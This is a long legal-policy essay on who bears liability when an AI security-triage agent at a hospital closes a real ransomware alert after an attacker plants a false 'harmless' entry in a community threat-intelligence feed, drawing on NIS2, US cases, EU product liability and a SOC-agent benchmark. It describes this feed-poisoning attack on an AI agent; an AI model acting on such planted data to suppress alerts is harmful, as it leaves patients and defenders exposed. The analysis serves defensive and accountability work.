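The harshest personal sanction in NIS2 is a temporary ban on an organisation's chief executive or legal representative. A regulator can seek it only after ordering the organisation to correct its failings, finding that the order didn't work, and setting a deadline that the organisation misses, so a single wrongly suppressed alert would not get anyone banned. The ban ends once the organisation complies, and it cannot be used against public administration bodies.

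People with the power to represent an essential entity, decide on its behalf or control it may also be liable for breaching their duty to ensure that it complies. A security chief who reports to a chief executive may not have that power, depending on national law. National law also determines when a regulator can penalise individual board members under DORA, as Few-Wiegratz (2026) explains in *DORA Management Body Requirements*, written for the compliance-software company SureCloud.

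Two American cases have shaped what security chiefs fear. In 2020, attackers hid malicious code in updates to SolarWinds' network-management software, which its customers then installed. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what companies tell investors, sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, in October 2023, alleging that they had misled investors about the company's security.

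In July 2024 a judge dismissed most of the case, including the claim that weak cybersecurity broke a law on internal accounting controls. That claim came closest to penalising poor security itself. Parker Poe's *Key Takeaways for Companies After SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark SolarWinds Enforcement Action* (2025) reports that a narrow set of fraud claims about the company's security disclosures survived, including against Brown. The SEC dropped those on 20 November 2025 and cannot bring them again, so no court decided whether Brown had misled anyone. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) attributes the dismissal to the agency's discretion and says it does not necessarily reflect the agency's position on any other case.

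According to American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit*, security leaders feared that the SEC's approach would turn honest internal risk assessments into weapons and discourage security chiefs from writing down weaknesses. The hospital's security chief could also be tempted to leave weaknesses unrecorded. A memo warning that the community feed accepts entries from any member would help the hospital limit the agent, but after an attack it would also prove that the chief knew about the weakness.

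The other case ended in a conviction. Joseph Sullivan was Uber's chief security officer while the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer-protection agency, was investigating a 2014 data breach at the company. Ten days after he testified to the FTC under oath in November 2016, he learned that hackers had broken in again and taken records of about 57 million users and drivers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Sentenced To Three Years’ Probation*, he told a subordinate that they "can't let this get out", arranged to pay the hackers, and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. He kept the breach from the Uber lawyers handling the investigation and later lied about it to the new chief executive.

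A jury found Sullivan guilty of two felonies in October 2022, and a judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine. He appealed, arguing among other things that the trial judge had wrongly refused two of his proposed jury instructions (The Record, *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan*). McKeown (2025), writing for the appeals court, upheld his convictions for obstruction of justice and for misprision, the crime of concealing a felony. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear his case on 29 June 2026 (*Order List*, 2026), which leaves the convictions standing.

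Sullivan's crime was hiding a breach, and the claims that survived longest against Brown concerned public statements. Neither man was held liable for failing to stop an attack. If the hospital's security chief tells the board and the authorities that the agent closed the alert because of a false listing, neither case offers a basis for personal liability. That would change if the chief deleted the agent's log or falsely claimed that an analyst had reviewed the alert. Under NIS2, providing false or grossly inaccurate information about security measures is a serious infringement.

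The security chief has to answer to the board for the agent's broad permission, and shouldn't be the only person checking it. Austria's financial regulator, the FMA, accepts in *DORA* that a security chief may also run the function that controls technology risk, but only with enough independence. A chief who gave the agent its authority and then judged alone whether it was working would have trouble meeting that condition. The night analyst never saw the alert, and so isn't accountable for its suppression.

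### Opaque agents and feeds

The hospital group could object that it had no way to inspect what failed. The vendor doesn't reveal how its agent weighs evidence. The false entry looked like every other entry in the feed, and the group couldn't have known that someone had hijacked a contributor's account. It seems unfair to hold an organisation accountable for defects it couldn't have found.

Those who hold the deploying organisation accountable usually argue that a buyer who cannot inspect a product can still choose its supplier carefully and limit what the product may do. As part of the duty to secure the supply chain, NIS2 requires organisations to consider each direct supplier's specific vulnerabilities and the quality of its products and security practices. The hospital didn't need access to the agent's inner workings to ask whether one feed entry could be enough to close an alert. It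 also didn't need to know about this particular hijacking to see that a feed open to many contributors is only as secure as their accounts.

The agent's opacity also weakens the case for giving it so much freedom. Trent compares an agent to a new contractor, who wouldn't get administrator access and permission to act unsupervised on the first day. The hospital could have taken several precautions without understanding the agent's internal workings. It could have let the agent close alerts about lobby screens while sending those about critical servers to an analyst. It could have required a second, independent source before the agent relied on the feed to close an alert. It could also have tested the setup by adding a false "harmless" entry to a private copy of the feed and watching how the agent handled a staged attack.

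This reply has limits. If the vendor assured the hospital that the agent never closes an alert on the basis of a single source, and the hospital's own tests confirmed this, the hospital has chosen carefully and the fault lies elsewhere. A small clinic may have to accept the vendor's standard terms or go without the agent, and NIS2 scales its requirements to an organisation's size and costs. The hospital group can fairly be held accountable for how it chooses and limits suppliers, but not for the agent's hidden weighing of evidence, even if the group bears the loss because a contract caps what it can recover from the vendor.

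The objection mostly fails in the hospital case. The chief's permission covered every alert, on any machine, that the agent rated a false positive with high confidence. That confidence was the vendor's own measure, and the hospital had no independent evidence of how reliable it was when a feed was wrong.

### The attacker's crime as a defence

The hospital group could also blame the criminal, who deliberately hijacked an account, planted false threat intelligence and encrypted the hospital's files, while everyone else involved was trying to prevent that. Courts have often held that a deliberate crime breaks the chain of causation between an earlier person's carelessness and the harm.

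Under section 449 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, a careless person can still be liable for harm caused by someone else's crime if the likelihood of that crime is one of the hazards that made their conduct negligent. A security guard who leaves a warehouse unlocked can't escape liability by blaming the burglar. The same reasoning applies to a security operations centre (SOC), because its purpose is to guard against attackers.

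Pennsylvania's highest court applied similar reasoning to a real hospital group in *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018). Employees alleged that criminals had stolen personal data on about 62,000 current and former staff and used some of it to file false tax returns. The court held that UPMC owed its employees reasonable care in protecting the data because it had collected the data and stored it on an internet-connected system, and that the thieves' crime did not remove that duty. The ruling let the claim proceed but did not decide whether UPMC had been careless.

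The EU's Court of Justice reached a comparable result under the GDPR in 2023, after hackers took personal data on millions of people from Bulgaria's tax agency. The court held that a successful attack does not by itself prove that the security was inadequate, but that the data controller must prove it was appropriate. The controller also cannot avoid paying compensation merely because a third party did the damage. English judges have been less receptive to negligence claims. In *Warren v DSG Retail* (2021), the High Court dismissed a customer's negligence claim over a cyberattack on a retailer, partly because data-protection law already imposed a duty.

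How foreseeable the hospital's attack was depends on how broadly one describes it. Hospital security teams expect ransomware, but a false "harmless" listing that misleads an AI agent is harder to foresee because no case has been publicly confirmed. The hospital's lawyers would stress this unusual method. But courts generally ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable and don't require anyone to have predicted each step. On that approach, an attacker getting past the SOC and encrypting files is an ordinary risk of running a hospital network.

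A claimant in a negligence case would still have to prove that the hospital's carelessness caused the loss. If an analyst shown the same alert and listing would also have closed the alert, requiring approval would not have saved the files, and the claimant would have to identify another precaution that would have. Whether approval would have saved them depends on how well people catch an agent's mistakes.

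The hospital group's best defence would be a record of precautions against attackers of this kind, such as tighter limits on critical servers, regular checks of closed alerts and a test of what the agent does when a feed is wrong. Nothing in the security chief's blanket permission suggests that the group had such a record.

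## The case for holding the vendor accountable

The hospital's security chief let the agent close alerts when its confidence was high, but the vendor decided what counted as high confidence. At 03:10, a log search that found nothing unusual and one listing in a community feed were enough to meet that standard. The security chief may never have known what the standard was.

### What only the vendor can change

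The vendor sets how much evidence the agent needs before it suppresses an alert, how far it trusts each kind of source by default, and what it shows the customer afterwards. A customer can usually decide whether to turn on automatic closing, but can't rewrite the agent's instructions or see how the agent weighs a "harmless" listing against an otherwise unexplained connection.

Testing and repair also cost less when the vendor does them. Suppose 400 organisations use the agent and each spends $20,000 testing how it handles a false listing. Together they would spend $8 million, and none of them could fix what they found. The vendor could run the test once and send every customer the improved version. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi called the party in this position the "cheapest cost avoider" and argued that the law should generally make it pay for accidents. Because customers share the same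 design, an attacker who learns that a listing closes an alert at one hospital can also try it on the vendor's other customers.

Without liability, a vendor has little reason to make the agent more careful. Buyers can see how many hours an agent saves, but rarely how many attacks it misses. A more careful agent costs more to run and saves less time, so it looks worse in a sales demonstration. The security writer Bruce Schneier has argued for two decades that software companies will underinvest in security as long as their customers bear the cost of failures.

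Governments have taken up parts of this argument. In 2023, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in several other countries published *Secure by Design*, which asks software makers to "take ownership of customer security outcomes" and ship products in a safe configuration. Customers would then need a "loosening guide" explaining the risk of relaxing each setting, instead of today's "hardening guide" on how to make the product secure. A triage agent built on this principle would ship unable to close an alert based on a single outside source, and the security chief would have had to read a warning before changing that.

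The Biden administration's 2023 *National Cybersecurity Strategy* called for placing responsibility on "the stakeholders most capable of taking action to prevent bad outcomes" and proposed a law to stop powerful vendors from disclaiming all liability by contract. The law would have given companies that followed secure development practices some protection from lawsuits. Congress has not passed such a law.

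Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that EU lawmakers are split over bringing back liability rules for AI, and quotes a Green member of the European Parliament: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative". An exploding charger has plainly failed, but an agent that misses an attack may still be doing better than the overworked analysts it relieved. Blaming the vendor for the miss therefore requires showing that it could reasonably have built a better agent.

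### Five agent designs and a more careful one

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on that point. Its benchmark, ALERT-BENCH, replays four days of recorded activity from a test network, including a staged attack, through the kind of software that SOCs use to search their logs. An agent receives one alert with no supporting evidence, decides what to search for, and then dismisses or escalates the alert. The researchers check its verdict against an answer hidden from the agent.

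Researchers ran five common agent designs on 1,247 alerts, 225 of them attack-related. All five used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 language model and the same search tools.

- **Direct-Prompt** makes up to three searches and gives a verdict.
- **ReAct** uses each search result to choose the next search.
- **Self-Consistency** runs three separate investigations and takes a majority vote.
- **Self-Refine** criticises its own verdict and revises it.
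- **Chain-of-Verification** writes checking questions about its verdict, answers them and revises.

Direct-Prompt, the simplest method, did best but still missed 40.4% of the attacks. Chain-of-Verification did worst, missing 70.2% while processing more than six times as much text.

The investigation logs help explain these misses. When none of an agent's searches returned any records, four of the five designs dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts, and the fifth, Direct-Prompt, dismissed 80%. ReAct dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches all came back empty, but only 30.3% when at least one search found something. The agents treated an empty result as a sign of innocence, although it shows only that one particular search found nothing. This habit made almost no difference on harmless alerts, where dismissal was the right answer anyway, so a vendor that tracked only overall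 accuracy could easily overlook it.

Agents became less accurate when asked to check their own work. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 wrong verdicts but made 132 right ones wrong, while Self-Refine corrected 16 and made 79 wrong. Four of the five agent designs also made fewer successful searches before dismissing an alert than before escalating one, even though a dismissal permanently ends the investigation.

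Tsegai and colleagues then designed a more careful agent, AIDA. Language models fill its three roles, and an ordinary program runs the searches. A Strategist investigates, using up to five searches per round, and writes a verdict that cites its evidence. An Adversary receives the verdict and the evidence, but not the Strategist's reasoning, and checks for contradictions or gaps. A Judge then decides the case or orders another round, up to three in total. Every step goes into a ledger that the agents can add to but cannot overwrite.

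The Judge must have concrete evidence of an attack to escalate an alert. To dismiss one, it must have either positive evidence that the activity was harmless or an investigation thorough enough to justify closing the alert, and a search that finds nothing is not enough by itself.

AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts, or 3.1%. It sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the other designs. Attacks made up 18.0% of this sample, so any agent that caught them all would have had to escalate at least that share. Only about 12 of AIDA's 230 or so escalations were false alarms.

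The extra cost would be more noticeable in a working SOC, where real attacks are rare. AIDA cost about 11 cents per alert, compared with 1.6 cents for the cheapest design, which adds roughly $930 a day for a SOC with 10,000 daily alerts. If AIDA raised false alarms at the same rate as in the test, analysts would also receive nearly 120 harmless alerts a day. Most SOCs of that size could handle this, though the analysts' time would cost more than the computing.

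The Adversary and the Judge contributed less than the design suggests. The Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times in the main test, each time closing a harmless alert that the Strategist had wanted to escalate, so the Strategist had already flagged every attack that AIDA caught. In a smaller test on 300 alerts, the Strategist working alone caught as many attacks as the full system while processing less than a fifth as much text. Much of the improvement probably came from the way the system organised the evidence and from the Strategist's instructions, which were to treat dismissal as the higher-stakes decision and not to clear an alert just because a search found nothing. This strengthens the case against a careless vendor, since better instructions are much cheaper than two extra agents.

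### How far the results apply to the hospital

Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from two kinds of reconnaissance, probing a website for hidden pages and probing it for weaknesses in WordPress, a common publishing system. AIDA missed four of the other five, including one of the two in which the attacker gained greater control of a machine. Those numbers are too small to support a conclusion, but an attack that ends in encrypted files involves much more than probing. AIDA's instructions also include specific advice on reconnaissance alerts, and the researchers had adjusted the instructions using 170 other alerts from the same scenario.

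The researchers ran AIDA on a second scenario with more varied attacks, including password cracking and data theft. It caught 19 of the 20 attack alerts in a set of 337, but they didn't run the five other designs on this scenario for comparison. They also didn't test any commercial products. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and a vendor using a newer model might get better results from a simple design.

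The study shows that agents put too much weight on a log search that finds nothing, which is one of the two things that went wrong at 03:10. It doesn't show how they respond to a false listing, because nobody poisoned any data in the tests and the agents had no threat-intelligence feed.

AIDA might well have closed the hospital's alert too. A listing that describes an address as a harmless update server is the kind of positive evidence its rule for dismissal requires. The Adversary would have been little help as a check, because it can't run its own searches and would have found the Strategist's claim supported by a ledger entry based on the same listing. Something similar happened with the one attack AIDA missed in the second scenario. The Strategist searched too narrowly and found only the original alert, and all three roles agreed on a verdict from that incomplete evidence.

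To guard against poisoning, a vendor would need a further rule, such as requiring a second source that hadn't copied its information from the first. Tsegai and colleagues didn't test such a rule, but they warn that AIDA may decide wrongly when somebody has manipulated the evidence, and they recommend human review of high-impact decisions. Their results strongly suggest that vendors could have made agents much less likely to close alerts on weak evidence, but they are only indirect evidence that a vendor could have stopped this attack.

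### When a weak design is a legal defect

The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) treats a product's design as defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced its foreseeable risks and the product is not reasonably safe without it. Many U.S. states follow this test, while others judge a design by the safety an ordinary consumer would expect. Courts weigh the alternative's cost and its effect on the product's usefulness against the harm it would prevent.

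A claimant could use AIDA's figures on cost, speed and missed attacks to argue that a safer agent was practical. The vendor would reply that AIDA came out after the agent was sold and has never been exposed to a poisoned feed. The claimant would do better to propose a simpler safeguard, such as a rule that one outside listing can't close an alert on its own. American courts also disagree on whether software is a product, and they usually don't let a business recover purely financial losses through product liability.

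The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if nobody was careless. It covers software however the customer receives it, including software that runs on the vendor's own servers, and it counts the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer.

The new rules apply to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) set this date by changing "after 9 December 2026" to "after 8 December". Products already on the market before then stay under the old directive of 1985. But a software update that substantially modifies a product can bring it under the new rules, which matters for agents that vendors update constantly.

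Member states must also write the directive into national law by 9 December. Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), lawyers at Reed Smith, reported that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so by September. On 4 December, Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Ireland had still not published a draft.

Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. If a product's whole purpose is to prevent damage, as with the directive's example of a smoke alarm, courts must consider any failure to do so. A security agent looks like such a product. The existence of a better product does not by itself make an older one defective, so AIDA's results alone wouldn't win a case in Europe, but they could help show how much safety people can reasonably expect.

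Several rules make it easier for an injured person to sue over an opaque agent.

- **Evidence:** once the claimant has shown that the claim is plausible, a court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence. If the vendor fails to comply, the court must presume a defect.
- **Complexity:** if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. Lanphear and colleagues point out that Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive" from their proposals, which may lower the bar further.
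- **Crime:** a third party's attack doesn't reduce the vendor's liability if the product was defective.

The vendor can avoid liability by proving that the most advanced knowledge available while it controlled the product could not have revealed the defect. That would be hard to prove here, because researchers were describing attacks on AI-based threat intelligence by 2018. Finland does not allow this defence at all.

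The EU had planned a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for cases based on fault. The European Commission's 2022 proposal would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI did. It covered any type of victim or damage, so it could have helped the hospital group as well as its patients. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and lawmakers are now arguing about the gap this leaves.

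Some countries are acting on their own. Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework* describes a decree, in force since 30 September 2026, that gives anyone harmed by an AI system access to evidence and a presumption of causation that the defendant can rebut. In Britain, the Law Commission proposed on 8 October 2026 to treat software and AI systems as products. According to The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), the Commission's final report is expected in late 2027, after which the government would decide whether to legislate.

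### "The customer configures it"

Vendors can object that customers decide how to use the agent. This objection is serious in the hospital case, because the security chief gave the agent its blanket permission and connected the community feed.

The directive partly supports the vendor. A manufacturer is liable for defective components within its control, and these can include digital services such as live traffic data for a navigation system. A threat-intelligence feed does a similar job for a security agent. But a manufacturer is not responsible for a service merely because it made the connection technically possible or recommended a brand. The vendor built the connection that the hospital used, but it probably isn't liable for the feed itself unless it also authorised the feed or presented it as part of the product.

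An injured patient can blame the agent instead of the feed, claiming that it closed an alert too readily based on one entry, whichever feed that entry came from. Courts must consider a product's foreseeable uses and how other connected products will affect it. A vendor that builds a connection for community feeds can foresee that customers will use it and that some entries will be false. A line in the manual telling customers to choose reliable feeds wouldn't be enough to protect the vendor, because under the directive a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

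The hospital's carelessness also does not reduce what the vendor owes a patient. The directive allows a reduction when the injured person was negligent, and the patients had no part in configuring the systems.

The objection would be much stronger if the vendor had made the safe choice the default. If the agent had come with a rule requiring two independent sources, and the security chief had turned that rule off after reading a clear warning, the hospital would be mainly responsible for the closure at 03:10. In the case described, the attack succeeded because the hospital gave the agent broad authority to act and the vendor set it to require little evidence.

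### Liability caps and *Delta v. CrowdStrike*

In a dispute between the vendor and the hospital group, the contract matters more than product law. Vendors commonly disclaim any warranty, or promise, that their product will catch every attack. A liability cap limits what the vendor pays even when it has broken a promise. Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer and security executive, told the magazine Security Management that most cybersecurity vendors' contracts exclude or cap damages of this kind, which leaves a customer who wins in court with "a nominal victory". If the hospital group pays $200,000 a year for the agent and the contract caps liability at one year's fees, the group could recover at most 2% of a $10 million loss from the vendor.

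Other industries use similar terms for AI agents. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that the bank JPMorgan makes the client bear losses caused by its AI agent.

The leading test of such a cap involves CrowdStrike, which also sells a triage agent. On 19 July 2024 it sent out a flawed update to its security software that crashed more than 8 million Windows computers. Delta Air Lines says it cancelled more than 7,000 flights and lost about $500 million, according to Reuters' *CrowdStrike Defeats Lawsuit Over Major Outage* (2026). Delta sued in a Georgia state court, accusing CrowdStrike of skipping the testing it advertised. CrowdStrike's lawyer made much the same defence as a vendor that blames the customer's configuration, saying the company wasn't responsible for "Delta’s IT decisions and response to the outage", according to ABC News' *Delta sues cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike over tech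 outage that canceled flights*.

In May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe allowed most of Delta's lawsuit against CrowdStrike to proceed. ITPro's *CrowdStrike prepares for battle as Delta given go-ahead for outage lawsuit* quotes her noting Delta's claim that CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had tested the update on one computer. Delta's claim of gross negligence, meaning extreme carelessness, is especially important because Georgia courts generally don't let a contract excuse it. CrowdStrike's lawyer says Georgia law would otherwise limit any damages to single-digit millions of dollars.

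Delta's gross negligence claim may not last. CrowdStrike says, in FOX 5 Atlanta's *Delta allowed to proceed with lawsuit against CrowdStrike over outage*, that the judge acknowledged the cap and allowed the claim only under the lenient standards that apply early in a case. The claim depends on an alleged "confidential relationship" between the companies, which courts rarely find in ordinary business deals. Georgia also restricts claims for financial losses outside a contract. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* reports that Delta had already withdrawn a product liability claim.

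The case was still pending in January 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *Texas judge throws out second lawsuit over CrowdStrike outage*. No later ruling on the cap appears to have been reported. Passengers who sued CrowdStrike directly lost in June 2025 because a federal airline deregulation law overrode their claims, and they have appealed. That ruling has no obvious bearing on hospital patients.

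Even a win for Delta would be of limited help to the hospital group, because CrowdStrike wrote and distributed the faulty update itself, whereas the hospital's vendor relied on an entry that a criminal had planted in someone else's feed. The hospital group would have to show that failing to prepare for this was extreme carelessness. It would have a better chance if the vendor had never tested the agent with a false entry, since that test takes about as little effort as trying an update on one computer.

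### What the hospital and its patients could recover

The EU directive compensates only individuals, so the hospital group, which would probably have the largest loss, has no claim of its own under it. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to property or data. It excludes property used exclusively for work and data used even partly for work. Purely financial losses and breaches of privacy do not qualify by themselves.

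| Loss | From the vendor under the EU directive | Other possible routes |
|---|---|---|
| A patient is injured because treatment was delayed | Compensation, which no contract can cap | Negligence claim against the hospital group or the vendor |
| A patient loses a day's wages over a cancelled appointment but suffers no injury | Nothing | Depends on national law |
| The attacker leaks a patient's records | Nothing | Data-protection claim, usually against the hospital group |
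| The hospital group restores its files and loses income | Nothing | Contract claim against the vendor, up to the cap |
| The hospital group compensates injured patients | Possibly, if national law lets it take over their claims | Contract claim against the vendor, up to the cap |

An injured patient would still have to show, as in a negligence claim against the hospital group, that an analyst who received the alert would probably have stopped the attack. Under the directive, a court might ease that burden because the case is so complex, though the vendor could contest the point.

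The hospital group has most of its bargaining power before it signs. It could ask for a higher cap, the agent's measured rate of missed attacks, and a warranty that the agent will never close an alert based solely on one outside source.

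## The case for and against holding the intelligence supplier accountable

The vendor could have built an agent that needed more than one entry to close an alert, and the hospital could have insisted on it, but only the sharing community could have kept the false entry out of the feed. It ran the account that the attacker hijacked, decided what contributors could post without a check, and delivered the entry to every member.

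### What only the supplier can check

Subscribers usually can't vet contributors themselves. Dunnett and colleagues explain that contributors want to stay anonymous because admitting to an attack can hurt their reputation, while subscribers want proof that intelligence comes from a reputable source. A community can address both concerns by keeping contributors' names on file but hiding them from other members. The hospital group then has to trust the community about who is behind an entry. Only the community can notice when a contributor who normally reports phishing sites suddenly starts vouching for servers.

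The community could require a second sign-in step, hold each new "harmless" entry until another member confirms it, and notify members when it withdraws one. Members need the notice because deleting an entry doesn't reopen alerts that their agents have already closed. If the community had discovered the hijacking on the third day and warned its members, the hospital would have had six days to review its closed alerts.

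The community also knows how members use its data. Many feeds use STIX, a format designed for software to exchange threat intelligence, and deliver entries over automated connections. A supplier that publishes this way can't reasonably say it expected a person to read each entry before software acted on it.

### Free, fast and voluntary

Sharing threat intelligence is voluntary and often unpaid. Dunnett and colleagues point out that a contributor risks alarming its customers, helping competitors and revealing what software it runs, while a subscriber risks almost nothing. Many organisations therefore take intelligence without giving any, and contributors who get little back may stop sharing. Making contributors liable would add to the risk they bear, which is already much greater than the subscribers'.

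A community may also be far too small to cover a victim's losses. Suppose the hospital's community has 500 members who each pay $2,000 a year. Covering a $10 million loss at one hospital group would take ten years of the community's income.

Suppliers also argue that speed matters more than certainty, because an attacker may use an address for only a few hours and a carefully verified warning can arrive too late. This is a good defence of entries that mark an address as hostile, but a weak one for entries that mark it as harmless. If the community takes an extra day to confirm that an update server is safe, members investigate some false alarms they could have skipped, but the delay lets no attack through.

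The threat of lawsuits gives suppliers more reason to avoid false "hostile" entries than false "harmless" ones, which are the entries that can lead an agent to suppress a real alert. A business that a feed wrongly lists as hostile finds out quickly and can sue. The email marketer e360 sued Spamhaus, which publishes widely used spam blocklists, and won a default judgment of $11.7 million in 2006 after Spamhaus stopped defending the case. An appeals court cut the award to $3 in 2011. When a feed wrongly lists an attacker's server as harmless, the attacker has no reason to sue, and the victims seldom learn of the listing.

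### What the 2015 Act protects

The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 encourages companies to share threat data with each other and the government. The U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024) requires courts to "promptly" dismiss any suit against a private entity for sharing or receiving a "cyber threat indicator" or a "defensive measure" in accordance with the Act.

The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024) limit a cyber threat indicator to information "necessary to describe or identify" hostile probing of a system, security weaknesses and ways to exploit them, methods of tricking legitimate users, remote control of compromised machines, the harm an incident caused, or any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat, unless the law forbids disclosing that attribute. A defensive measure is a procedure, signature, technique or similar step that detects, prevents or mitigates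 a known or suspected threat.

The U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats* sets conditions for the protection. Companies must share for a cybersecurity purpose, so the protection does not cover the attacker. They must also remove personal information that they know is not directly related to a threat, and use a security control to protect the indicators from unauthorised access.

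An injured patient might use that last condition against the community. If contributors could log in with only a password, the patient could argue that the community had inadequate security and so lost its protection. The community would reply that the clause is meant to stop outsiders from obtaining indicators and doesn't cover planting false ones. No court appears to have settled the point.

The Act sets no standard of accuracy for private suppliers and creates no duty to share intelligence, warn anyone or act on intelligence received. It also leaves suppliers' other legal defences in place, including Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. A community that only relays its members' entries would almost certainly rely on this defence.

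The U.S. Code's *Sharing of information by the Federal Government* requires the federal government to have procedures for promptly notifying recipients when an indicator it sent them proves wrong. The Act imposes no such duty on the hospital's community.

The Act would give the hospital group little protection. It bars suits over receiving indicators, but closing an alert is a separate decision. It also bars suits over monitoring, which it defines as acquiring, identifying, scanning or possessing information. Closing an alert doesn't fit that definition.

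### Whether a false "harmless" entry is a threat indicator

The Act's wording probably doesn't cover a false statement that an address belongs to an update server, because even a true statement of that kind doesn't describe or identify a threat.

The community could reply that the address was an attribute of a threat because it was part of an attack. But the entry concealed the threat, so the entry can hardly have been "necessary" for identifying it. The community could also call its allow-list a defensive measure, since clearing away false alarms helps analysts find real attacks. That reasonably describes the list as a whole, but not an entry that prevented detection.

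A false entry can still fall under the Act. The clause on federal corrections refers to indicators "known or determined to be in error", which implies that a mistaken indicator is still an indicator. The Act therefore probably protects a supplier that wrongly lists a legitimate website as hostile, but not one that wrongly lists an attacker's server as harmless. Congress may not have considered the second case. STIX has a "benign" label for activity that isn't suspicious by itself, and the Act has no equivalent.

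Losing the Act's protection wouldn't by itself make the community liable. A claimant would still need a legal basis for the claim, such as negligence or product liability, and would have to overcome any other defence.

### The Act's status in December 2026

The U.S. Code gives the Act's original expiry date as 30 September 2025. According to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026), it lapsed during that autumn's government shutdown and again in early 2026, before being extended to 30 September 2026. A stopgap funding bill then extended it to 11 December 2026. MeriTalk's *House Passes Stopgap Funding Bill With Key Tech Program Extensions* reports that the House passed the bill 370–48 on 1 September. President Trump signed it the next day, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline With Iran War Funding Limits Still*.

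The Act is therefore still in force in early December 2026, but it expires within days. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* explains that the House's annual defence bill would extend it through 2035. However, a Senate vote to begin debate on defence legislation failed in July. Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026) reports that negotiators are considering attaching the defence bill to the next stopgap funding bill, a move some appropriations leaders oppose. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) attributes the longer-running deadlock to Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee and wants any long-term renewal to restrict government pressure on social media companies.

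The date on which a company shared an entry could decide a lawsuit. The Act still protects what companies did under it before a lapse, but it would protect an entry shared during a lapse only if the law that revived the Act also applied to that period.

### What suppliers promise

Suppliers usually promise little about accuracy in their terms. URLhaus, a free list of web addresses that spread malware, has long offered its data "as is" and on a best-effort basis. Commercial suppliers commonly use similar disclaimers, although paying customers may be able to negotiate better terms.

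Automated Indicator Sharing is the Department of Homeland Security's free exchange of threat indicators for companies and agencies. The department told participants that it would not validate indicators because they wanted speed and volume and would do their own vetting. If subscribers then leave the vetting to an agent that accepts the feed without checking it, the indicators go unvetted.

| | Commercial feed | Sharing community | US government feed |
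|---|---|---|---|
| Promise of accuracy | Usually disclaimed, sometimes negotiable | Usually none | None for Automated Indicator Sharing |
| Confidence ratings | Common, by the supplier's own method | Often left to contributors | Added when the government has useful information |
| Duty to correct errors | Depends on the contract | Depends on the community's rules | Procedures for timely notice, required by the 2015 Act |
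| What a subscriber could recover | Usually no more than the contract's cap | Usually little or nothing | Very little, since federal law bars most misrepresentation claims against the government |

STIX allows a supplier to attach a confidence rating from 0 to 100 but doesn't require one. A rating affects who should answer for a mistake. If the community had rated the false entry at 20 and the agent had relied on it anyway, the vendor and the hospital would have ignored a warning. If the community had rated it at 95 after hearing from a single contributor, the community would have vouched for an entry it hadn't checked.

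An "as is" clause binds the members who accepted it. Patients never accepted it, so the community couldn't rely on the clause alone to defeat a patient's claim.

### Flight charts and a mushroom encyclopedia

A patient could also argue that the feed was a defective product, and might then not have to prove carelessness. American courts have treated some published information as a product and some as expression. No court appears to have applied these cases to a threat-intelligence feed, so the comparison is the author's own.

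Two federal appeals courts have treated charts for pilots as products. *Aetna v. Jeppesen* (1981) concerned a plane crash near Las Vegas that killed everyone on board. Jeppesen made its charts from the government's landing procedures. The figures on its Las Vegas chart were correct, but two drawings of the same size used scales that differed by a factor of five. The court accepted that the misleading drawings made the chart defective. In *Saloomey v. Jeppesen* (1983), the chart wrongly showed a full instrument landing system at a West Virginia airport.

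*Brocklesby v. United States* (1985) is closer to the hospital case. A cargo plane crashed in Alaska after Jeppesen accurately reproduced a faulty government landing procedure in a chart. The court held that Jeppesen could be liable for the chart even though the error came from the government. The hospital's community also passed on someone else's false information, though that information came from a criminal.

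In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia to choose wild mushrooms to eat. The court refused to treat the book's ideas as a product and held that the publisher had no duty to check their accuracy. It feared that liability would discourage people from sharing ideas. It compared a flight chart to a compass, and the encyclopedia to a book about how to use a compass.

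By that comparison, a list of hostile and harmless addresses resembles a chart because it presents technical data in a fixed format and subscribers use it as a tool. A written threat report is more like the encyclopedia, so a supplier might be liable for a false listing but not for the same false claim in a report. This distinction is less convincing when an agent uses the intelligence, because it can act on either the list or the report before any person reads it.

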